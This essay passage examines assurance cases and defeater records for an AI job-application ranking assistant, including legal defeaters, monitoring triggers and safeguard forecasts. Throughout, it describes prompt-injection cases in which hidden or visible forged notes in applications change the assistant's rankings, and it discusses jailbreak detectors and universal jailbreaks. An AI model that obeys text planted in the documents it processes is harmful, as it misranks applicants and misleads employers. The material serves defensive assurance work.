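Some of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no clear rule for when to stop searching for defeaters. Other safety methods offer guidelines for deciding when an analysis is complete. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how a system could fail and what would follow.

Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "indefeasible" confidence. People must be confident that the top claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement. This is a sensible goal, but reviewers cannot use it by itself to decide when to stop searching, because nobody can inspect doubts that everyone has overlooked. They can only inspect the search: who took part, what they wanted to find, and whether the last few rounds produced anything important.

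Bloomfield and Rushby write that the confidence needed depends on the claim and the decision. A trial with one employer whose staff read every application can begin after a modest search for defeaters, but a release to employers who reject hundreds of applications unread needs a longer search.

A rough check on completeness is to compare two independent searches, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose the developer's engineers find ten defeaters and outsiders, without seeing the list, find eight, including four of the engineers' ten. The outsiders found 40% of the engineers' defeaters. If their eight are also 40% of all the defeaters, there are 20 in total. The two groups have found 14 between them, so six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

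Someone still has to decide when the search for defeaters has gone far enough. The 2025 paper describes a "sentencing statement", suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby, in which an evaluator declares in the first person that the case supports its claim. The evaluator also has to explain how they explored doubts and what evidence could prove the claim wrong. The statement makes a named person responsible for ending the search, though the search may still be incomplete.

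### Counting resolved defeaters

Eliminative argumentation measures progress by counting defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues write *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters identified and *x* is the number resolved. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, but 4|5 means that four of the five identified defeaters have been resolved, not that the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Confidence should rise as people identify and resolve more defeaters, though the method does not define by how much.

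Suppose two developers each report 4|5 for the claim that manipulation rarely changes a ranking. The first still has to check a few applications in Maltese, while the second has not dealt with forged notes that work 30% of the time. The second developer has a much bigger problem, but both report the same count because the count doesn't measure severity.

The count also leaves out defeaters that nobody has raised. Before anyone thought of the forged notes, the second developer could have reported 4|4. Discovering the problem lowered the score to 4|5, although the developer now knew more about the assistant. A developer who wanted a better score could add ten trivial doubts, resolve them and report 14|15. Developers can also pad the count without meaning to. According to Diemert and colleagues, practitioners can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which might inflate confidence in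 the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

People disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence in the argument or only restore it to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. Those who favor an increase think the developer deserves some credit for having looked and found an answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. The credit should probably depend on whether the test that resolved the doubt could have exposed a real problem.

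### Putting a number on confidence

Other methods assign a probability to each part of the argument and use these to calculate confidence in the top claim. According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several such methods, but had little success or found the results implausible. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

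The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks. If the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With example values between 60% and 90%, multiplying the parts' confidences gave about 17% confidence in the claim, and the more cautious method of adding up the doubts gave zero. A more thorough argument also tends to score worse, because every extra claim adds some doubt.

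Of the 19 practitioners, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some pointed out that a baseless number is worse than none, because people trust numbers. But none of the 13 clearly reported having used such a method on a real system. The only person with a positive opinion had done so, but the group included only two users, which is too few to settle the matter.

Defenders of numerical confidence estimates have replied in several ways. Some have designed new methods to avoid particular faults. One team changed its mathematics because multiplying fractions had distorted the results, though Diemert and colleagues knew of no use of the new version on a real system. Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the argument is sound, then use numbers mainly to compare options, not to decide whether a system is safe enough. The 2025 paper supports this approach and adds that estimating confidence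 can improve a case even if nobody trusts the final figure.

The second reply is the most convincing, because a comparison can still be correct when errors affect both options equally. But if a method's totals are implausible, its comparisons need checking too.

### Which defeater to investigate first

A developer with several open defeaters has to choose an order. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step. Next come defeaters that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if sustained, because those changes could make other work useless. The team ranks the rest by a score:

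score = (w_P × P + w_I × I) / (w_E × E)

P is the probability that the defeater will be sustained. I, the impact, is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the defeater were refuted. E is the effort needed to resolve the defeater, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the three weights, *w*, beforehand.

In the paper's example, one defeater is that people may not notice a new kind of cyberattack in time. It has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so with all weights at 1 it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The other is that managers under pressure may not shut the system down. It scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should investigate the cyberattack defeater first.

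These probabilities are hypothetical. To obtain real ones, the paper suggests asking 50 copies of a language model to estimate each probability, showing them one another's answers and asking again. In a trial with GPT-4o-mini, seven of eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%. The answers were consistent from run to run, but copies of one model share blind spots. The estimates are also too close together to help much with ranking the defeaters.

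Suppose the job-application case has three open defeaters:

- **D3 (legal):** The lawyers' opinion relies on a single overall rate, not the separate rates requested in the guidance. Nobody has investigated this yet.
- **D4 (technical):** Employers overlooked some kinds of hidden text, so the second test left them out.
- **D5 (technical):** The tests include too few applications in Maltese.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the developer is 98% confident in M1 (the test record), 80% confident in both R1 and C2, and 90% confident in the side-claim that a 1% rate is good enough. Multiplying these gives 56% confidence in C0, the top claim. Refuting D3 would raise C2 to 95%, refuting D4 would raise R1 to 90%, and refuting D5 would raise R1 to 81%.

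| Defeater | Probability | Impact on C0 | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| D4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

D3 comes first because it challenges the reasoning step beneath C2. D4 comes next because it could require a new filter and another full test, whereas D5 would probably require only some extra tests. The developer therefore doesn't need the scores, which would have put the Maltese applications first.

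D5 scores highly because it takes little effort to check and because the formula adds probability and impact. A doubt that is likely to be right can therefore score highly even if it hardly matters. Multiplying probability by impact before dividing by effort gives 0.22 for D3, 0.04 for D4 and 0.03 for D5, which seems a more sensible order. The paper recommends checking how far the weights affect the result. It also assumes that the defeaters are independent, which is wrong if a single search through old applications would settle both D4 and D5.

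The score leaves out how much harm a defeater could cause and when a legal duty begins. Article 15 will not bind the developer until December 2027, but applicants can hide text today. In 2026 the developer could reasonably investigate D4 before D3, but by the autumn of 2027 that order would be risky.

### Which doubts a developer may accept

Bloomfield and colleagues let a developer accept a defeater as a residual risk only if it is "suitably insignificant". The 2025 paper explains that someone has to assess how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, but that Assurance 2.0 seems to provide no method for this.

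D5 is easy to assess. The second test supported a limit of about 0.6% on changed rankings. If one in 1,000 manipulated applications is in Maltese and all of those succeed, the overall rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, and C1 still holds. But for an employer in Malta, nearly every manipulation might work, so the developer should either test the assistant in Maltese or exclude such employers from the claim.

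A doubt about unknown attacks is much harder to assess. If the developer relies on monitoring to detect new tricks and somebody doubts that the monitoring would work, nobody can estimate the harm from the tricks it might miss, because nobody has imagined them yet. The 2025 paper suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. For example, having staff read a random sample of low-ranked applications would limit the damage from many kinds of manipulation, including unknown ones.

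A developer cannot exempt itself from the law, but it can accept some uncertainty about what the law requires, since lawyers can rarely rule out every other reading. If they conclude that the guidance in D3 almost certainly does not apply to this assistant, the developer can accept the remaining doubt and explain why.

A known breach is different because C0 states that the assistant's robustness is lawful. Accepting a defeater makes the calculation treat that defeater as false. If the lawyers have concluded that the assistant breaches a duty already in force, accepting that breach would leave C0 marked true when its authors believe it is false. This applies even if the likely fine is small, because the breach is still unlawful.

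Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 lets the developer decide that a breach does not count, even a minor one, although engineers accept minor flaws all the time. Both articles do leave some room for judgment. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, so a flaw may be too small to breach it, but the developer should make that argument under C2. Article 9 lets the developer judge whether the remaining risk to people is acceptable.

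A developer that finds a breach can repair the assistant, withdraw it from the country concerned, or remove the word "lawful" from C0 and tell its executives that the case no longer covers the law. The executives might still release the assistant, but they could not cite the assurance case as evidence that the release is lawful.

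## What should the record of a defeater contain?

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater appears in the diagram as a red oval containing a sentence. For D1, the sentence is "The tests leave out a kind of manipulation that makes up at least 1% of manipulated applications." An engineer who joins the developer two years later can see what D1 says and that it no longer blocks anything, but not who raised the doubt, which version of the assistant it concerned, or why her predecessors stopped worrying about it. If a new release starts reading hidden text again, she will need all of this to decide whether D1 matters. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend describing the original problem and its solution, but they don't specify what the description should contain.

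It is especially important to record why a defeater was dismissed, because dismissals can be wrong. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) describe the case they built for CERN's collider. They classified three of its 105 defeaters as "not relevant". CERN's experts then found that two of the three were relevant, although existing precautions already dealt with both. The experts could correct the mistake because the team had given them a list of every defeater and its category, including the dismissed ones.

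The record should also give the reasoning behind a defeater's status, because a one-word status can be ambiguous. An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who investigated the loss, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that the contractor, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard around that pipe was both. "Open" might mean that an engineer was working on the hazard or that nobody had looked at it. An empty space for the reasoning might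 have been harder to overlook, although someone would still have had to do the missing work.

Recording reasons is established practice for hazards, but there is no equivalent standard for defeaters. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells project teams to keep their list of hazards up to date throughout a system's life. When they finish reducing a risk, they should also record the argument that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

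### Sixteen criteria and a form

*Defeater Cards* proposes a form for recording defeaters. Gohar, Hunter, Cohen and Lutz, who built the seven-category taxonomy, wrote the paper with two colleagues. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly on assurance cases but also on AI audits and software design, and drew on their experience of building cases. Two of them independently coded the papers for gaps and good practice in documentation, and the team turned the results into 16 criteria under five themes.

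| Theme | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Provenance | How people found the defeater; what event brought it to light; the version and stage at which they found it |
| Auditability | The expertise of the people or tools involved; a trail of their contributions and challenges |
| Justification and scope | Reasons for raising, ranking or dismissing it; its premises and assumptions; its severity and likelihood; the conditions in which it applies; the component it affects |
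| Mitigation | The remedy and its limits; monitoring and conditions for another look; residual risks; how reliable the remedy and its evidence are |
| Dialectic reasoning | Objections, replies and alternative scenarios; the status and decisions at each round of review |

The card starts with a line of metadata, then arranges these details under who, what, when, where, why and how, and ends with a space for comments. The team kept the details out of the diagram, citing earlier work which found that adding them soon makes a diagram unreadable.

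Their main example is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect and avoid other aircraft.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the drone, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, keywords, type, status, date and version of the card | A doubt about the validity of evidence, still open; first version, from March 2025 |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The claim that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards. When its sensors disagree, it switches between "avoid" and "ignore". Found in simulated trials and confirmed in flights over Arizona in 2024 |
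| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Several sensors should back each other up, but badly calibrated ones amplify shared errors. Assumes that sensor noise is alike in all environments. Moderate to high, with late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights |
| Who? | Automated tools, people's expertise | No tools; experts in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud; 15% of 100 test missions; operational testing |
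| Where? | Component, operational context | The software that combines the sensors; daytime flights in mixed visibility |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability, limitations, residual risks | Keep the camera from pointing too near the sun. Results from 50 flights stayed within 95% confidence bands. Not available on every aircraft. The drone may still miss other aircraft |

The card is much more informative than the red box it replaces, partly because it gives enough detail for a reader to see what is wrong with it. The description lists both radar clutter and poor visibility as causes, but turning the camera away from the sun does not reduce radar clutter. The reliability entry does not give the fault rate after the remedy. The severity entry treats a delay of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, which makes sense only if the delay is added to the normal reaction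 time. The card and the paper's text also attach the defeater to different claims, C3.2 and G1.2, with slightly different wording. The record should therefore quote the affected claim in full as well as giving its number.

The paper's other example is a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations. Its card has the status "mitigated" but also lists remaining sensitivity to temperature and to ageing chemicals, which someone who read only the status would miss.

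No one has yet shown that the cards help. *Defeater Cards* uses two case studies to demonstrate feasibility and leaves user studies for later. It reports that reviewers could understand the cards, but gives no measurements. An experiment could test whether the cards help by giving some engineers a diagram and others the same diagram with cards, then changing the system and counting how many old defeaters each group correctly reopens.

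### A card for the forged notes

Here is D1 on such a card, as it might look after the developer repaired the assistant. The dates and version numbers are invented.

| Part of the card | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|
| Metadata | D1; hidden text; evidence validity; third version of this card; raised 2 March 2026, changed 8 June 2026; refuted |
| What? | Affects R1, "The test applications resemble the manipulated applications that the assistant will receive." The tests left out hidden passages that imitate the assistant's own notes. A reviewer suspected a gap, and applications from employers confirmed it |
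| Why? | Clean tests support C1 only if they resemble real manipulation. Assumes that employers notice forged notes about as often as other tricks. The notes changed 60 of 200 rankings, so the overall rate could have been above C1's 1% limit |
| Who? | A reviewer with experience of security testing; two test engineers; no automated tools |
| When? | Applies whenever the assistant reads text that people can't see; 2% to 5% of manipulated applications; found in assistant 1.0, repaired in 1.1 |
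| Where? | The step that extracts text from files; all kinds of job |
| How? | Version 1.1 ignores text that a human reader cannot see. Two of 1,000 randomly sampled manipulations still changed the ranking, which supports a limit of about 0.6%. Forged notes in visible text are outside this repair. No residual risk accepted |
| Comments | Refuted by D2, which relies on the random sample. See D4 for manipulations that employers may have overlooked |

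Filling in the assumptions is useful in itself. Anyone who records the assumption that employers notice forged notes as often as other tricks will probably ask whether it is true, and that question leads to D4, the doubt about overlooked kinds of hidden text.

The first theme includes the version of the system in which people found the defeater, but the card's "version" field is for the version of the defeater itself. The drone's card doesn't identify the software the drone was running. This omission is serious for a language model, so I put the assistant's version under "When?" on D1's card. A separate field would be better, and it should also name the underlying model.

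The "Who?" field also has a drawback. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording people's professional background but not their identities, to protect their privacy. Readers can then judge a reviewer's expertise but can't contact the reviewer. The developer could keep a separate contact list.

### A card for a stricter standard

The next card concerns a legal defeater that does not exist yet. Suppose a draft harmonised standard on cybersecurity requires developers to test against attackers who adapt to the defence, and the job-application developer has not done this. *Defeater Cards* allows this kind of entry, since its trigger field can hold "anticipated regulatory changes", but the card lacks fields for much of what a lawyer would want to know.

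The rows marked "added" are a new proposal. They do not come from the paper, and nobody has tried them out.

| Part of the card | Entry for D6 |
|---|---|
| Metadata | D6; harmonised standards; legal (added type); first version; 5 October 2026; open, not yet attached to the diagram |
| What? | Affects the lawyers' step from C1 to C2. Their opinion relies on tests with manipulations that did not adapt to the assistant's defences. Source: the draft standard |
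| Why? | Authorities may judge an "appropriate" level of robustness against the standard. Assumes that the final text keeps the stricter test. C2 and C0 would lose support, but C1 would not |
| Who? | A lawyer who did not write the opinion; an engineer who knows how to run adaptive tests |
| When? | Acceptance of the final standard by the Commission; a single event; after release |
| Where? | No component; sales to employers in the EU |
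| How? | Run an adaptive test and ask for a new opinion. A second law firm will check the reading. The draft may change. An authority might still reject other proof |
| Provision and version (added) | Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as in force on 5 October 2026; second draft of the standard |
| Jurisdiction (added) | All EU member states; no effect on employers who use the assistant only in Canada |
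| Who is bound (added) | The developer as provider, and any agency that sells the assistant under its own name |
| Date of application (added) | Article 15: 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems covers the assistant. Standard: when the Commission accepts it. No effect on earlier conduct |
| Authority of the source (added) | The draft has none. The final standard will be voluntary but give a presumption of conformity. It cannot overrule the Court of Justice |
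| Competing interpretations (added) | A: a random sample of real manipulations remains adequate proof (the developer's lawyers). B: "appropriate" will include resisting attackers who adapt (the reviewing lawyer). C2 relies on A |

Most of the original fields also work for a legal defeater. A doubt about a standard needs a rationale, assumptions, limitations and a source as much as a doubt about a test does. A few fields fit badly. "Component" is empty because the defeater concerns an opinion, and "frequency" means little for a duty that applies every day once it begins. Under "reliability", a second lawyer's view has to replace the test statistics. The "type" field also needs a new entry because the taxonomy of Gohar and colleagues has no legal category.

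Each extra field prevents a particular mistake. Without the date of application, an engineer might treat the draft as binding today. Without the draft's authority, she might think that failing to follow the final standard would make C2 false, when it would only weaken the argument for C2. Without the version of the provision, she might rely on an opinion about last year's wording that may no longer apply. If the card recorded only the interpretation the developer prefers, a reader would not know that C2 depends on it.

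These fields have a precedent in the standards body OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), which defines a format that lets computers process legal rules. The format can represent jurisdiction, time and exceptions to rules. *OASIS LegalRuleML* (Palmirani, Paschke and Athan, 2015) also lists authority and "alternatives", which are different readings of the same text. The format describes rules rather than doubts about an assurance case, so it supports the choice of fields but doesn't show that the card works.

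D6 is recorded only on a card for now, because attaching it to the diagram would leave C2 unsupported on the basis of a draft standard. This works as long as somebody is assigned to track the draft and attach D6 when the standard is final.

### The labour

*Defeater Cards* acknowledges that complete records take significant time but does not estimate how much. As a rough guide to scale, Viger and colleagues spent 91.9 workdays on the CERN case, including time to study the collider's protection system. Spending half an hour on a card for each of the 105 defeaters would have added about seven days, or 8%. Spending half a day on each card would have added over 50 days, more than half the original effort.

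To limit the work of writing cards, the paper suggests that software fill in most of the metadata and that card authors concentrate on critical information without trying to be exhaustive. It also recommends starting with assurance cases that change often and in which one group builds the system and another maintains it. A manager may have to insist that the builders write the cards, since they do most of the writing although the maintainers benefit most.

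A developer could also use a short card for minor doubts. D5, the doubt about applications in Maltese, hardly needs six headings. But the two defeaters mistakenly dismissed in the CERN case looked unimportant, so even the short card should state why the developer dismissed or accepted the defeater and which version of the system that decision covered.

### Secrets and candid notes

A complete card for D1 explains how to cheat, since it describes the trick, gives a success rate of 30%, and identifies the step that reads the file. The developer has repaired its own assistant, but a competitor's product may still be vulnerable. According to Viger and colleagues, strict non-disclosure policies already limit how much companies share about their assurance cases. *Defeater Cards* instead publishes 12 further cards from seven systems for others to reuse, but doesn't discuss what an attacker might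 learn from such a collection.

Splitting the record would be a reasonable safeguard, though this too is a proposal. The card would record that a kind of hidden text defeated R1, how much it mattered and how the developer repaired the assistant. A restricted file would hold the working passages, and the card would list who may open it. Outside evaluators need access to that file, under a confidentiality agreement, to check the repair. Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, can hide defeaters from view, but Bloomfield and colleagues intend this to reduce clutter, so a developer shouldn't assume that it will keep the passages secret.

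A legal card with the note "we probably don't comply with Article 15" could later help a regulator or a rejected applicant make a case against the developer. Legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with a lawyer confidential, may protect the note, but the rules differ between countries. They generally protect the advice but not the facts behind it, and showing the advice to outsiders can end the protection. Advice from a company's own lawyers may get less protection than advice from an outside firm. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. Investigations under the AI Act may follow other rules, so the developer should check which rules apply before anyone fills in the cards.

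The developer can reduce this risk by separating facts from legal advice. Engineers would write "the last filter blocked 40 discriminatory recommendations in a month" and leave it to the lawyers to say whether that breaches Article 9. The card would give the provision, the open question and the status, and refer to a legal opinion that the lawyers keep.

If the rationale on D3's card reads only "see privileged advice", an evaluator outside the company cannot check why the regulator's guidance supposedly doesn't apply. She should then treat C2 as unsupported for her own purposes, unless the developer supplies a second opinion written for outsiders.

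### Defeater hacking

A developer can also keep detailed records of the wrong defeaters. *Defeater Cards* uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters so that a case looks more robust than it is. The job-application developer might write 40 cards about unusual fonts and rare languages, all resolved, and none about forged notes. Or it might include forged notes but record their severity as low. The form could make this worse, because a thick file of completed cards looks like hard work.

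Requiring a rationale and a severity for every card offers some protection, since a reviewer can challenge what the developer wrote. It doesn't help with a card that nobody wrote. For that, the paper briefly suggests three further safeguards, which the developer could apply as follows:

- **Formal completeness criteria:** Every side-claim and every legal provision in the case must have at least one card, or a written explanation of why it has none.
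- **Automated elicitation from logs and failure histories:** Each complaint from an employer about a suspicious ranking opens a card automatically, and only a named person can close it.
- **Third-party assessment:** Outsiders draw up their own list of defeaters before they see the developer's, then ask about the differences.

The first is the easiest to cheat, because one trivial card per claim would satisfy it. The second is harder to manipulate but finds only failures that somebody noticed. Outsiders offer the best protection against deliberate omission, provided the developer cannot choose what they examine. Their reports should state the conditions they worked under, for example that they had two days and no access to the restricted file. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that there is no established standard for reporting the circumstances of an AI audit, and proposes a checklist.

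A developer that is plainly in breach of a duty could misuse the legal card by listing two "competing interpretations", one of which no lawyer outside the company would defend, to present the breach as an unsettled question. The card should therefore name who holds each interpretation and cite support for it, such as a ruling, official guidance or a signed opinion. If the developer can cite nothing for an interpretation, the reviewer should strike it out and assess C2 without it.

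## What sends a recorded defeater back for review?

On D1's card, the developer noted that the repair didn't cover forged notes in visible text. That limit will matter if applicants start writing them that way. A Defeater Card has a field for such triggers, but somebody still has to watch for them.

A trigger is an event or date that requires someone to reopen a defeater or a claim. A count of changed rankings can set off an alarm automatically, but a lawyer has to read a court ruling before it can trigger a review.

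### Dynamic safety cases

Safety engineers have long known that cases go out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* complains that standards demand revisions but offer little advice on how to make them, and that one change can cause a "ripple effect" through requirements, argument and evidence. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that engineers keep re-checking while the system runs. It has a cycle of four stages:

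1. Identify the doubts about the argument, and what one could measure to detect them.
2. Monitor those measurements in operation.
3. Analyse what the data mean for the argument.
4. Respond by changing the system, its surroundings or the argument.

The usual measurement is a safety performance indicator tied to a particular claim. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim needs review. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also connects such measurements to the risk model behind the safety case. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a similar system for the most capable AI models, borrowing its indicators from the self-driving car industry.

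*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that a safety argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. That criticism is fair for the job-application developer's first test, which already had a gap on the day of release, but not when applicants invent a new trick or the legislature passes a new law a year later.

There is little practical experience so far. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write that applications remain scarce.

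### An indicator for C1

Nobody can check C1's 1% limit directly, because nobody knows where each applicant would have ranked without the planted text. Suppose that each month the developer takes a random sample of 300 manipulated applications from employers' files, removes the planted text, and ranks each application again in the same pool. The developer counts a ranking as changed if the applicant's position moves by more than it normally does between two identical runs.

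The developer then has to choose how many changed rankings should set off an alarm. The table gives the probability of an alarm in any one month.

| Changed rankings needed for an alarm | True rate 0.2% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 58% | 94% |
| 7 or more | Almost never | 3% | 39% |

An alarm set at one changed ranking would go off almost every other month even if the true rate were 0.2%, a fifth of the permitted rate, and the engineers would soon stop taking it seriously. An alarm set at seven would rarely be false, but in most months it would miss a doubling of the permitted rate. Three is a reasonable compromise, because at a true rate of 0.2% the alarm would go off by chance only about once every three and a half years.

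Three changed rankings should only raise a doubt about C1, since they do not show that it is false. Seven would be counter-evidence, because a sample with that many is unlikely if C1 is true.

### From an alarm to a decision

In March 2027, the ranking changes in five of the 300 applications. The monitoring software attaches a new defeater, D7, to C1: "Manipulation changes the ranking in more than 1% of manipulated applications." The developer has marked D7 in advance as an exact defeater. Nobody has investigated it yet, so C1 and C0 become unsupported. If the true rate were exactly 1%, five or more rankings would change in about 18% of months.

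An engineer reads the five applications. Four contain forged notes in small but visible print at the foot of the page. She searches the old cards for "forged notes" and finds the limit her predecessors recorded on D1's card, so she doesn't have to wonder whether the original repair has failed.

She then tests a new random sample of 1,000 manipulated applications, and the ranking changes in 19. A result that high would occur less than 1% of the time if C1 were true. The developer accepts D7 as true, so C1 is false and C0 remains unsupported. R1, the claim that the test applications resemble real ones, has also failed, because the sample from 2026 contained hardly any notes of this kind.

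The developer could relax C1 to 3%, which the new sample would support, but C2 and the side-claim about adequacy would then need new arguments. Instead, the product director suspends the ranking for employers who reject applicants unread and lets the others keep using it with a warning. A repaired version later changes three rankings in another 1,000 applications. This result supports a limit of about 0.8%, which is enough to refute D7.

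This alarm worked because employers noticed the forged notes. A trick that nobody notices never enters the monthly sample, so the count stays reassuringly low. Sampling from all applications would avoid this problem, but if one in 100 contains planted text, staff would have to examine about 30,000 to find 300.

*Defeater Cards* criticizes monitoring frameworks more broadly for needing triggers specified in advance and not supporting changes in context. For instance, the monthly count would not show that an employer had stopped reading low-ranked applications.

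### Comparing the filters in use with the ones on the shelf

One way to look for unnoticed tricks is to run detectors that are not in use. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, the companion paper by Momcilovic and colleagues, includes this in a three-cycle architecture.

In the primary cycle, a user enters a prompt and detectors measure properties such as its length, the size of its character set, or how improbable it is under a language model. A rule then classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the user receives either an answer or a warning. The paper calls relying on this cycle alone naive, because doing so assumes the detectors will keep performing well as prompts change.

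The secondary cycle keeps the assurance case current. Information about the detectors in use goes into the assurance case, and from there into documentation for users and auditors. After a certain number of prompts, or when another rule requires it, the system also runs the prompts through detectors and combinations of detectors that it has not deployed. It compares their coverage and accuracy with those of the deployed detectors, and the developer decides whether to change the detectors or their thresholds.

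The tertiary cycle deals with failures. Output detectors flag unexpected answers, which may come from attacks that the input detectors missed. The developer of the underlying model can use these anomalies to retrain it, and the auditor sees those that count as incidents.

Suppose the job-application developer applies the secondary cycle to 10,000 applications. The deployed filter flags 80, and an unused pair of detectors flags 100, including 70 that the filter also flagged. Staff read the other 30 and find planted text in 24. This would be good evidence for D4, the doubt about manipulations that employers overlooked. The comparison alone would not have shown this, since all 30 extra flags might have been false alarms. It also cannot reveal an attack that both sets of detectors miss.

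The paper describes an early prototype with simple detectors written in Python, some of which combine pairs of metrics using classifiers trained on known jailbreaks. A graph database holds the assurance case, and GPT-2 answers the prompts. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than the models developers now need to protect. The paper reports no measurements of how well the detectors work, and leaves to future work whether the architecture helps developers assure robustness or auditors check compliance. None of the 19 actions it lists starts with a change in the law, so a new ruling would not trigger any of the three cycles.

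### A claim that includes a forecast

The monthly sample for C1 detects a problem only after rankings have started to change. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to act before the top claim becomes false. Their hypothetical developer claims that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold, and keeps this claim current with three policies:

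- Release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- Keep testing the safeguards for as long as people can use the assistant. The testers may spend months on an attack, search the internet for known ones, and buy them on black markets.
- If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, improve the safeguards within a month or restrict access.

The developer turns the test results into a risk estimate with a formula. If novices make *a* attempts a year to cause the harm, and each success does damage *D*, the expected annual damage is

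R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is their probability of success after time *t*. The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the second quantity uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, presumably by mistake.)

The safeguards lower the risk by costing people time. If a novice can put *Q* questions a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* questions take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same questions also take E(r) days of looking for ways around them, so

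p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, suppose an attempt requires asking the assistant 50 questions at five a day, and getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. The safeguards then delay any chance of success from day 10 to day 70, by which time most people may have given up. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any question as if it had no safeguards, that delay shrinks to almost nothing.

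Clymer and colleagues simulate that event. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to carry out an attempt. A developer who responds within one month therefore has two months to spare. The claim stays true despite the failed safeguards, provided the developer acts on the forecast.

This is the most complete account I know of how a case for a language model's safeguards could stay current, but some of its support is weak. The evidence that the developer will respond in time is mostly the developer's own policy. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills, which would be better evidence. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, say that one month is arbitrary, and warn that overcautious tests may be "crying wolf".

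One month would be too long for the job-application assistant. If its employers receive 10,000 applications a month and 1% contain planted text, 100 applications are manipulated. If all 100 applicants copied a published passage that works 40% of the time, it would change 40 rankings before the deadline. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits slow threats, and they leave fast ones as an open question. Their claim also covers only risk, so a change in the law could not defeat it.

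### Triggers that a lawyer has to read

Most legal triggers have no threshold that software can check, but the developer can still decide in advance who watches for each one and when the review starts. The following list is a proposal for the job-application case.

| Trigger | Who watches | When the review starts | What it reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty begins to apply | Lawyer, from a calendar | Early enough to run any missing tests | The claim that the case covers every duty in force |
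| A new standard | Lawyer and test engineer | At the draft, then at the Commission's acceptance | The step from C1 to C2 |
| Official guidance | Lawyer | On publication, including drafts | C2, and whether the system is high-risk |
| A court case | Lawyer | When the Court publishes the question, then at the ruling | C2, for earlier versions as well |
| A serious incident | Everyone | At once | The claim about Article 9, and any claim that relies on the guardrail that failed |
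| A change to the assistant or its advertised purpose | Release manager and sales staff | Before the change | Every claim that depends on the old version or purpose |

A known date is the easiest trigger to handle, but the reminder has to come well before it. If D3, the doubt about separate success rates, requires 2,691 tests and the developer can run 200 a week, the testing takes almost 14 weeks. A reminder in November 2027 would then be too late for a duty that begins in December.

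The developer also gets some warning of court rulings. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can refer a question to the Court of Justice, which publishes the question and usually takes more than a year to answer. The developer could open a card when the question is published and work out how each possible answer would affect C2.

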